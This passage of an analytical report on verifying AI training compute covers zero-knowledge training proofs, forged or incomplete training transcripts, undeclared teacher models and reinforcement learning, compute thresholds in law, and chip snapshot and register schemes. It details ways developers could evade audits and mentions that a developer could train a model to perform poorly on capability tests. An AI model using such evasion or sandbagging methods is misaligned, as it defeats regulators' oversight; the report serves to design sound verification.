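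Proving the rounding takes many more equations. The prover has to split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then show that the hardware's rounding rule leads from the inputs to the output. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that one multiplication and addition needs about 90 equations. The random test for matrices also stops working, because A(Br) and Cr round at different points and can differ even when the prover is honest. Recent theoretical work allows such tests to accept small errors, but someone would again have to find a tolerance that separates rounding from cheating.

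### Proving a sample of the steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues (2025) that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training about 500,000-fold. Their own design avoids most of this cost by proving only small parts of the run, in the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure, including the order of additions.
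2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. At every step of the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer, and the trainer publishes the hashes in a chain. A device that the auditor controls separately hashes the traffic between the machines.
4. When the chain is complete, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer must prove.
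5. The trainer re-runs the selected steps on its own GPUs. It then proves that the selected numbers match the published hashes and the recorded traffic, and that they follow from the declared arithmetic.

The trainer still re-runs part of the training, but does so itself, so the data and weights stay with the trainer. GPUs do the re-run at full speed outside the proof, which only has to check selected results. For each matrix product, the proof checks a sample of 4,605 entries. If 1% of the entries were false, the chance that this sample would miss them all is about 10⁻²⁰.

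Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. At that price, proving all 1.2 million steps of Llama's run would cost about $17 billion. They therefore suggest a mix of checks, most on a single operation and only ten on a full step. This would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

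The figure for a full step is probably too low for real training, because it assumes only 2,048 tokens. Meta's batches grew to about 16 million tokens, and each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. At 90 equations per multiplication, checking the same number of entries in full would take over 200 times as long. The auditor could avoid this by checking only some of the partial sums that the machines exchange, but that would leave more of the step unchecked.

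Sampling is also unlikely to catch a developer who can hide a secret run in one spliced step. An auditor who samples 1,000 of Llama's 1.2 million steps has a less than 0.1% chance of selecting the false one. The design does keep the data secret, and it needs no tolerance.

The trainer must also be able to reproduce any step that the seed selects. A copy of Llama's weights is about 810 GB, so the weights from the last 100 steps alone would take up about 81 TB. To cover earlier steps, the trainer would have to keep far more copies or regenerate the weights exactly from checkpoints. The auditor could instead divide the run into periods and check each one before the trainer deletes the records for that period.

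### Why someone has to watch the network

Like any commitments, the published hashes can misrepresent what the cluster ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worry about commitments to "phantom computations", which are internally consistent but never ran on the cluster. For example, a developer could compute a small, permitted run in advance on other machines, then publish its hashes at a believable pace during the inspection while the declared cluster trained a larger, secret model. Every sampled number would pass, because the arithmetic behind the hashes is correct.

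The auditor's device closes this gap by recording what the machines send to one another. In a large run, one machine may compute the first layers of a network and send the results to another machine, which computes the next layers. The device hashes that message as it passes. When the auditor later selects one of those results, the trainer must prove that the same number appears in its commitment and at the right place in the recorded message. If the run never took place on the cluster, there would be no recorded message to match. Extra training steps would also show up, because the device would count more exchanges than the trainer declared.

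The strongest version uses a device that the auditor installs on the cables. A weaker version relies on programmable network cards that sign their own records. It would be easier to introduce, but someone could defeat it by tampering with the cards or their software.

Either way, the device needs the position of each number in a message. Nvidia's communication library, which most clusters use, has no stable public message format, and the layout changes with the settings. The device also can't capture traffic inside a machine, where typically eight GPUs exchange data over their own links. The security analysis assumes that the trainer doesn't collude with whoever holds the device's secret key. A device on one cluster also provides no information about training on another.

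### Estimates for a system nobody has built

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their method to add about 2–10% overhead to training. Most of that comes from making the training deterministic. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100 GPUs, they measured a slowdown of 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Llama 3.1 405B used a context of 8,192 tokens, so the upper end of the range is the better guide for a model like it. Hashing the intermediate results would add an estimated 0.5–1.5%.

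The measurements don't cover tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers among the GPUs in one machine. The best deterministic setting the researchers found for communication between those GPUs reduced bandwidth by 64%. They hope a custom program will avoid most of that loss.

They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The schedule depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has done in floating-point arithmetic for a full language model. Their first target is a transformer with only a million parameters. If proving the backward pass is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

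Hardware faults are another of the 13 problems. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of Llama's size. An honest trainer who re-ran such a step would get different numbers from the ones it had committed to, and the auditor could not tell the fault from cheating. Deterministic training doesn't prevent these faults, so exact replay has the same problem.

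The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, and traffic inside a machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the design could be extended to these cases without being replaced. But many leading models involve several of them, so even a prototype finished on time could verify only part of such a model's training.

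### A valid proof in a failed audit

A proof can be sound and still mislead the people who rely on it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked audits in which a company proves in zero knowledge that its model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. Their attacks did not require breaking any cryptography.

Their main example is an insurance company that makes money by denying claims. An auditor wants proof that the company's model judges claims accurately, and tests it on cases the company has already seen. The company builds its training data from those cases, giving each one the correct label and surrounding it with slightly altered copies labeled "deny". It then honestly trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The tree gives the correct answer on every test case, but approves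 a new claim only if it is almost identical to an approved test case.

In one experiment, a model passed the audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on new cases from the same source. A proof of training would not have caught this, because the company did train the model on the data it committed to. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data didn't catch it either, because the company could add copies of the audit cases until the two looked alike. Most of the experiments used decision trees and small public datasets. Preliminary tests suggest that the attack also works on neural networks, but Luck and colleagues did not try it on large language models.

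Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their proofs are correct about the audit data, but the auditor wants to know how the model will behave on other data. The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases. Liang and colleagues follow this order in their proofs of a model's loss. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor can be over 99.9% sure of rejecting a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the agreed limit. The auditor can't safely reuse the cases once the company has seen them.

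Changing the order doesn't work for training data, because the developer has to choose the data before training. One scheme that Luck and colleagues examined proves that a developer used differentially private training, which adds noise to the updates so that no single record can influence the model much. If the developer includes one person's record many times, that person gets far less protection than the certified level, but the proof is still valid because the developer followed the algorithm exactly.

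Proofs about where data came from have a similar limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can prove it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) have the developer commit to a list of its data's sources and licenses and prove that the training followed the list, but someone outside the developer's control still has to confirm that the list is true.

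Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own personal record, and the developer could then prove that every record has a different signer. This would prevent the duplicates, but they leave an efficient version to future work. The method would be much harder to apply to the trillions of words in a language model's training data, because most of that text has no identifiable author to sign it.

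## Can a valid transcript bound the compute behind a model?

A valid transcript can show that a developer used at least a certain amount of compute on a model, but not that the developer stayed within a limit on training compute. Other work may have contributed to the model, and the log of one run has no evidence of work outside that run.

### Lower and upper bounds

The compute behind a model has two parts:

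C_total = C_declared + C_omitted

C_declared is the compute in the transcript, and C_omitted is all other compute that contributed to the model. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can calculate C_declared from the architecture and the number of training tokens. All it knows about C_omitted is that it can't be negative, so the transcript gives a lower bound:

C_total ≥ C_declared

To show that it kept to a limit L, the developer needs an upper bound:

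C_omitted ≤ L − C_declared

If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and the transcript accounts for 8 × 10²⁴, a verifier checking compliance has to rule out more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of omitted work, a quarter of the declared compute.

A client who has paid for a training run needs only the lower bound. A regulator can use it too, but only to show that a model is above a compute threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a genuine transcript of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP proves that the model is above it, whatever else the developer did, but a transcript of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't prove that the model is below it.

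It is possible to set an upper bound on the declared run itself. In the cryptographic design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes a maximum before training, and each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute of step t, where F(t) ≤ published maximum

This takes one extra addition and one comparison per step. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step on average. With a maximum of 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer could not have produced a valid proof beyond about step 316,000 of 1.2 million.

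Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three ways a developer could understate the compute of such a run. If the model is larger than declared, the auditor can tell by opening part of the weights, because their dimensions don't match the declared architecture. If the developer runs extra training steps, the auditor's device counts too many messages between the machines. If the developer uses extra data, it can't prove that every batch came from the committed dataset. When it trains on α times as much data as it declared, a share 1 − 1/α of the auditor's requests for such proofs will fail. With ten times the data, 90% fail, so an auditor who makes two requests will catch the developer 99% of the time. If the developer used only 10% more data than declared, the auditor would need 49 requests for the same confidence.

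These checks cover only the declared run, and the running total starts at zero even if its starting weights came from earlier training.

### A shorter history for finished weights

The forgeries researchers have published since 2021 are an even bigger threat to compute limits than to ownership claims. A thief wants a transcript that accounts for a full training run, while a developer who has broken a limit wants one that accounts for less and already has the finished weights to build it around. In the one-weight example, a developer who took 100 steps to reach 5 could log a single step from 0 with a batch of 10. That step is valid and a replay gives exactly 5, but the transcript records only 1% of the work.

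Suppose a developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model and needs a transcript showing 9 × 10²⁴ to stay under a limit of 10²⁵. Jia and colleagues required only that a forgery take at least as much computation as the training it describes. Even if that requirement is met, the developer could forge the transcript with as little as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18% of what it has already used.

The attack with altered images, by Zhang and colleagues, is also more useful to a developer who wants to understate its compute. On CIFAR-10, their basic version saved time only if the forged transcript was at most about 5% as long as the real run. Such a short transcript would look odd in an ownership dispute, but it suits this developer. The developer also doesn't need to save time, so it could use longer forgeries that take more time than the real training did.

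Shavit therefore asks inspectors to establish both that the transcript is valid and that no other valid transcript could have led to the same weights. Otherwise, the developer could hand over whichever valid transcript shows the least compute. Nobody has proved this uniqueness for large neural networks.

A verifier cannot reliably detect hidden compute by checking whether a model performs too well for its declared compute, because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. An inspector who trusted those estimates would have suspected Anthropic of hiding compute when it reported its real figures. A dishonest developer could also claim that its algorithms are better than outsiders think.

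The verifier could test that explanation by training much smaller models with the declared method and data, then extrapolating their performance to the full size. If the finished model is far better than the extrapolation, the transcript probably leaves something out. But this test would not reveal help that came through the data, because the small models would benefit from it too.

### Compute that a true transcript leaves out

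A developer can understate the compute behind a model without forging anything, because an honest transcript of the final run can omit the six kinds of compute listed in the table. Most of these are ordinary parts of AI development, so a developer may leave them out without meaning to deceive anyone.

| Omitted compute | Checks that can reveal it | Checks that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training, presented as a fresh start | Regenerating the starting weights from a declared seed; usually also the statistical test for random weights | Replay of later segments |
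| Training of an undeclared teacher model | Records of chip use, if they cover the machines that trained the teacher | Replay, tests of the starting weights, the memorization test |
| Generation of synthetic data | Records of chip use that separate data generation from other work | Replay, the memorization test |
| Discarded runs and experiments | A register of every run, backed by records of chip use | Any check on the final run's transcript |
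| Answers written during reinforcement learning | A replay that also regenerates the answers, if the procedure declares them all | A replay of the weight updates alone |
| Earlier or parallel parts of a split run | Tests of the starting weights, for parts that follow one another; records from all sites, for parallel parts | Replay of one part on its own |

#### Earlier training

A company that spends 4 × 10²³ FLOP on further training of Llama 3.1 405B adds only about 1% to the compute behind the model. If the company names Llama as its starting point, a regulator can add the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reported. If it starts from its own unpublished model, the regulator needs transcripts of every earlier training run, back to random initialization, and the total is unknown if any are missing.

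#### Teacher models and synthetic data

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Suppose a developer trains a student with 33 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer declares that amount. But the developer doesn't declare that one trillion of the tokens came from a teacher with 500 billion parameters, which took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

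The transcript passes every check, from the memorization test to a complete cryptographic proof, because all of it is true. But the total depends heavily on what the verifier includes:

| What the total includes | Compute | Compared with a 10²⁵ limit |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Also the teacher's writing of 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Also the teacher's own training | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 530% |

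The second row assumes that the teacher uses 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 10¹² per token. If the teacher had written all 10 trillion tokens, the writing alone would have taken 10²⁵ operations.

At the speed Meta reported for its GPUs, training the teacher would take about 35 million GPU-hours, compared with 1.4 million for the student. A company that had to account for all its chips would struggle to hide that much compute. But the teacher might belong to another company that sells access to it, and then the student's developer may not know how much compute went into the teacher.

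The verifier could also look for signs of a teacher in the dataset. If the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, the transcript has to include them, because a replay would fail without them. If the student learned from ordinary text, a teacher is harder to detect, because web pages now contain a lot of writing by language models. Even clear signs of a teacher would not show how much compute its training took.

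It is also unclear how to divide a teacher's compute among its students. If ten students share the teacher in this example and each counts a tenth of its training, each adds 5 × 10²⁴ and stays below 10²⁵. To estimate what a student might be able to do, it makes more sense to count the teacher's training in full for each student, because a student doesn't learn less when the teacher has other students.

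Generating data can take more compute than training, even when the teacher is no larger than the student. Suppose a developer generates text with a model the same size as the student, with N parameters, and keeps one text in ten. Each kept token then takes 20N operations to produce, compared with 6N to train on once. The dataset contains no trace of the discarded texts.

#### Discarded runs

A developer might train five models with different settings, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and release the best one. That model's transcript accounts for 4 × 10²⁴ of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used. The developer used the discarded runs to decide which weights to release, though those runs did not change the released weights directly. A run that crashed because of a faulty chip is different, since the developer probably learned nothing from it.

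Requiring developers to commit to every run before it starts would put abandoned runs on record, but only if the verifier could detect unregistered runs.

Larsen and Dean propose tracking compute for a whole company instead of a single model. The company would keep a database of all its compute, measured in GPU-hours, and label each job with details such as its purpose, the model and the type of chip. The database should include experiments, failed runs and data generation. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, research that makes models more capable takes 66% of all compute.

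#### Reinforcement learning

Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model writes eight answers of equal length (called rollouts) to each question and learns from one of them. For each token of answer length, writing the answers takes 8 × 2N = 16N operations and the weight update takes 6N. A transcript that covers only the updates therefore includes 6N of the 22N operations, or 27%.

A transcript that leaves out reinforcement learning can hide a large gain in ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the versions of Claude Sonnet that people call 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss in pretraining (the initial training on a large collection of text, before reinforcement learning) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

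In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer could prove that a declared run included no reinforcement learning. But the proof would cover only that run, so the developer could still apply reinforcement learning to the finished weights afterward.

#### Split runs

Four companies could take turns training one model, each starting from the previous company's weights and using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Every transcript would be genuine and show less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the final model would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Tests for random starting weights would show that the last three companies had started from a trained model, and the verifier could then ask for the earlier transcripts and add up the compute.

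A developer can also split a run across several sites at the same time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and expect violators of an international agreement to work this way. If slow connections between the sites caused no delay, ten sites of that size could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A report from one site would cover only a tenth of the compute shown in a transcript of the whole run.

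### Accounting for everything else

An upper bound requires evidence about all the chips a developer could have used. Shavit describes the aim as proving that a forbidden run did not happen, in part by proving which other runs did. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data center lists what its chips did, inspectors verify the list, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. In symbols:

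unexplained chip-hours × compute per chip-hour < compute of a forbidden run

Transcripts help by reducing the number of unexplained GPU-hours. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, provides about 144 million GPU-hours in a year. At Meta's training speed, that is enough for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 6.9 million GPU-hours, just under 5% of the total, so the records must account for more than 95% of the cluster's GPU-hours to rule one out.

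Larsen and Dean warn that their basic logging method would not hold up against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for their purpose of checking how a company divides its compute. But on the cluster above, a 6% error is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a run over the limit. At the same percentage, a company with ten times as many GPUs could hide ten such runs.

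A bound on total compute gets weaker as a company grows, unless the auditing improves at the same rate. A verifier can still use other information about the unexplained chip-hours. If they are scattered over thousands of chips and many months, for example, the developer would have struggled to use them for one large run.

### What the law counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the European Commission and take on duties such as assessing and reducing those risks. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the threshold was still in force in June 2026 and point out that it depends on companies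 reporting their own compute.

Under the Act's preamble, training compute includes the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after its large pretraining run begins as development of the same model, so the provider can't restart the count by dividing the work into stages. If another company modifies the model, it normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law and aren't binding.

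In the example above, the preamble clearly covers generating the trillion tokens produced by the teacher, which brings the student's total to 3 × 10²⁴. It doesn't mention the teacher's own training. The total is five times the threshold if that training counts as an activity meant to improve the student, and well below the threshold if it doesn't. This difference is far larger than the 30% error that the guidelines allow in compute estimates. Discarded experiments are another uncertain case, since they improve the developer's knowledge but not the weights.

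President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It referred to the computing power used to train a model but didn't list which activities to include. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, signed in September 2025, and expressly included later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

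American politicians and companies are again debating a federal compute threshold. In November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation, the former Trump administration adviser David Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models use about 10²⁷ and that the proposed cutoff would burden smaller developers. Four days later, Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶. Both figures could be right, because a few models could be much larger than the rest. Still, lawmakers don't know within a factor of ten how much compute they would be regulating.

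### How much a bound would be worth

Even an exact upper bound on compute would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. If that is right, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would already have missed most 2026 Claude models.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post about these figures, backslashN (2026) calls them bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. According to the post, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. Plan A, one proposed agreement, assumed that companies could safely publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training takes less compute than people thought,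 smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to do so.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. The largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that one took 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient, in which case repeating it would still take 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates is a reason to doubt them. But the calculation shows why algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit without making it useless. At any moment, a developer with more compute can still train a better model with the same algorithms.

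In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who considers this much better than compute alone because efficiency gains appear to account for much of the acceleration in AI research. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms.

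But perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. The comparison is rough because the tests used different settings. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

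Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that perplexity is also easy to manipulate. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within a perplexity limit. They would accept perplexity as one part of a larger set of rules, but they prefer other ways to slow development.

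Anthropic's alternative is to combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to building new systems. These measures are closer to what regulators care about than a count of operations. But most require an existing model, and a developer could train it to perform poorly on the tests.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, so a regulator can require approval or extra safeguards in advance. Compute is also measured in the same unit at every company, whereas perplexity depends on the text each company uses for testing. Large runs need thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and Shavit points out that this, unlike the choice of an algorithm, leaves a physical trace. Scher and Thiergart use compute limits as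 a stand-in partly because the field doesn't yet know how to write an agreement in terms of safety itself.

Compute also limits the search for better algorithms, since researchers need it to test them. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it allocates its compute and let independent evaluators monitor the figures. A verified total would include the compute used for experiments and teacher models, which a single transcript omits.

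How accurate a bound must be depends on how it is used. If crossing a threshold only leads to closer inspection, a regulator can set the threshold low and accept examining some harmless models. It can also inspect a model below the threshold that performs surprisingly well. A treaty that bans runs above a limit needs a more accurate bound, because one undetected run may defeat the treaty's purpose.

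Regulators could lower a limit as algorithms improve, but eventually they would reach a level they can't enforce. Shavit notes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features that monitoring requires, and that governments may be unable to find them all. The number of untracked chips determines the smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect. At the speed Meta reported, 1,000 untracked GPUs could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, already above the EU threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 8,000 GPUs.

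## How can transcripts be tied to the chips that did the work?

A developer can leave a secret training run out of its transcripts, but the run still needs chips. If declared work accounts for nearly all the time of every large AI chip, too little is left for a secret run. Shavit turned this idea into a monitoring scheme in 2023. Chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, developers match each fingerprint with a training transcript, and governments keep a register of who owns which chips.

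Each part of the scheme guards against a different way of cheating. If a developer hid the fingerprints from a forbidden run, inspectors who examined a random sample of its chips would probably find one. If it reported the fingerprints with a false transcript, a replay might expose the transcript as false. The scheme needs the register because a developer could also train on chips that nobody knows about.

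### Saving the weights in memory

A large model's weights don't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split them into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip, which updates its shard at every training step. In Shavit's design, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the work at random moments, so that the developer can't predict them and swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The firmware copies the shard to ordinary storage, which the developer keeps, and computes a hash of the shard. It then stores the hash where no other program can change it, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

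A snapshot limits which histories the developer can claim. In the one-weight world, suppose a developer trained from 0 to 4 to 5, and the chip saved a snapshot at 4. A run from 2 to 3 to 5 is also valid, so replay alone can't show which run took place. The snapshot rules out the second run, which never passes through 4.

Saving snapshots more often slows training, so Shavit's calculations assume that each chip saves only one every ten days on average. Over 30 days, each chip has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of saving at least one, and a run on 1,000 chips produces about 3,000 snapshots.

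The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and training programs store them in different places. Shavit suggests also saving a copy of the running program, so that an inspector can work out later where the weights were. A harder problem is that the same chips run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish these from training. Until someone solves this, some chips will have to be exempt, and the scheme guarantees nothing about those.

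### Requiring the original transcript

The developer must supply a transcript that leads to each snapshot, and it has to be the original one or very close to it. Shavit calls a protocol that enforces this a proof-of-training-transcript.

In the formal definition, a forging method A starts from the true transcript T and produces one with substantially different data or settings. The protocol is "F-hard" if every method that takes less than F computing time satisfies

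Pr[verifier accepts A(T)] ≤ 1 − e

Shavit wants F to be as high as possible, but e matters just as much. With e = 0.05, the definition would allow a forgery that passes 95% of the time, so a useful protocol needs an e close to 1.

Shavit leaves a provably secure protocol to future work, but snapshots make some known forgeries harder. Random replay usually misses a splice because a splice needs only one false segment. But the chips that did the secret training also saved snapshots of weights that don't appear in the declared run. In the earlier one-weight splice, the developer jumped to a secretly trained weight of 20. If a chip had saved a snapshot when that weight was at 17, the developer would also need a transcript that passes through 17.

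With thousands of snapshots, the developer would have to invent an innocent history for most of the secret run. Many segments of that history would be false, and random replay is good at catching false segments when there are many. This advantage disappears if the secret training took place on chips outside the scheme, because the verifier then sees only the splice.

The easiest way to fake such a history is probably to keep the real checkpoints and replace the forbidden data, as in data forging. These forgeries are hardest to detect when they replace only single examples, so the scheme should expose a run that used mostly forbidden data more reliably than one that used a few forbidden documents.

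A snapshot covers only one chip's shard of the model, so a forger might try to match that shard and invent the rest. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging the whole model, because the other layers determine the shard's inputs and gradients. He gives only an informal argument for this.

Commitments are also more useful when chips record them. If the firmware logs a hash of the planned data and settings at the start, the verifier knows that the developer fixed them before the chip saved its later snapshots. To train first and commit afterwards, a developer would have to do the real training on unmonitored chips or also find a transcript for the snapshots saved during that training. Shavit notes that this approach is difficult to extend to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its training data during training.

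The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer must then commit to a transcript without knowing everything the verifier will check.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips took part in a forbidden run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being innocent, so the chance that 300 inspections find at least one of the guilty chips is

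1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

About 5% of the chips used in a prohibited 30-day training run will not have saved a snapshot. Allowing for this raises the number of inspections to 314.

Shavit's general formula gives the number of chips, s, to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))) × T_m / T

Here p is the desired chance of finding a chip used in the run, H is the compute the run uses, a is the number of operations a chip can do per day, and C is the number of chips the company owns. The run lasts T days, a monitoring period lasts T_m days, and each chip saves an average of f snapshots per day. The run needs H / (a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives the share of the company's chips it needs. The factor with the exponential is the chance that a chip has saved a snapshot. The final factor reduces the number of inspections per period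 when the run lasts several periods.

With p = 90% and a 30-day period, Shavit calculates these numbers of inspections per year:

| Compute of the run | Chip-days on H100s at full speed | Inspections if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.47 million | 60 | 6,020 |

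Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit also considers a future with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

These figures assume that every chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second, but Meta's did about 4 × 10¹⁴ when training Llama 3.1 405B. At that speed, a run occupies about 2.5 times as many chip-days, which reduces the inspections to roughly 40% of the numbers in the table. However, for a run of a given size, the number of inspections grows in proportion to the total number of chips, and the world may already have more than 10 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate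 that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone.

With this formula, Shavit promises to catch only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from before a run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. To catch runs just above a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would have to set H at half that.

A developer gains little by training more slowly on fewer chips. If it uses 100 chips for ten months instead of 1,000 for one, 300 inspections a month add up to 3,000, and the chance of finding a chip used in the run is still 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Spreading the run over several companies is more effective. If ten companies each own 100,000 chips and contribute 100 to the run, 300 inspections at one company have only a 26% chance of finding one of those used. To restore the 95% chance, the verifier would have to treat the companies as a single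 owner and inspect 3,000 chips among the ten.

All these percentages are the chances that inspectors examine a chip used in a violation, not that they recognize the violation. Inspections are effective against an owner who hides or deletes logs. If the owner reports every log but supplies false transcripts, catching the violation depends on how well the verifier can detect forgeries.

### Keeping a register of chips

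Inspectors can draw a fair sample only if they know about every chip. Shavit proposes starting at the factories, since fewer than two dozen worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. An international group of governments would count the chips there and follow them through cutting, packaging and sale. Whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. A register would link each finished chip's permanent serial number to an owner.

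The inspections also test the register. An inspector asks to see a chip with a particular serial number, and an owner who has secretly sold that chip can't produce it. The inspector then reads the chip's log and looks for signs of tampering.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because many small sites can now train a model together. They think it is highly feasible to count chips on site and watch them with cameras, and that governments could start within a year or two. Chips sold before the register existed would be harder to find.

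### Chip time without an explanation

Snapshots show what a chip was doing at only a few moments, so to rule out a secret run, the owner also has to account for nearly all the time in between. A cluster of 16,384 H100s can do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at the speed Meta reported. If a tenth of that chip time is unexplained, it is enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

An owner could also account for every hour and still hide a run by exaggerating how long the declared work took. Meta's chips ran at about 40% of their theoretical speed, and Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach around 50%. An owner who declares 40% but achieves 50% finishes the declared work in four-fifths of the time claimed. On this cluster, the spare time would allow about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

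Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to close this gap:

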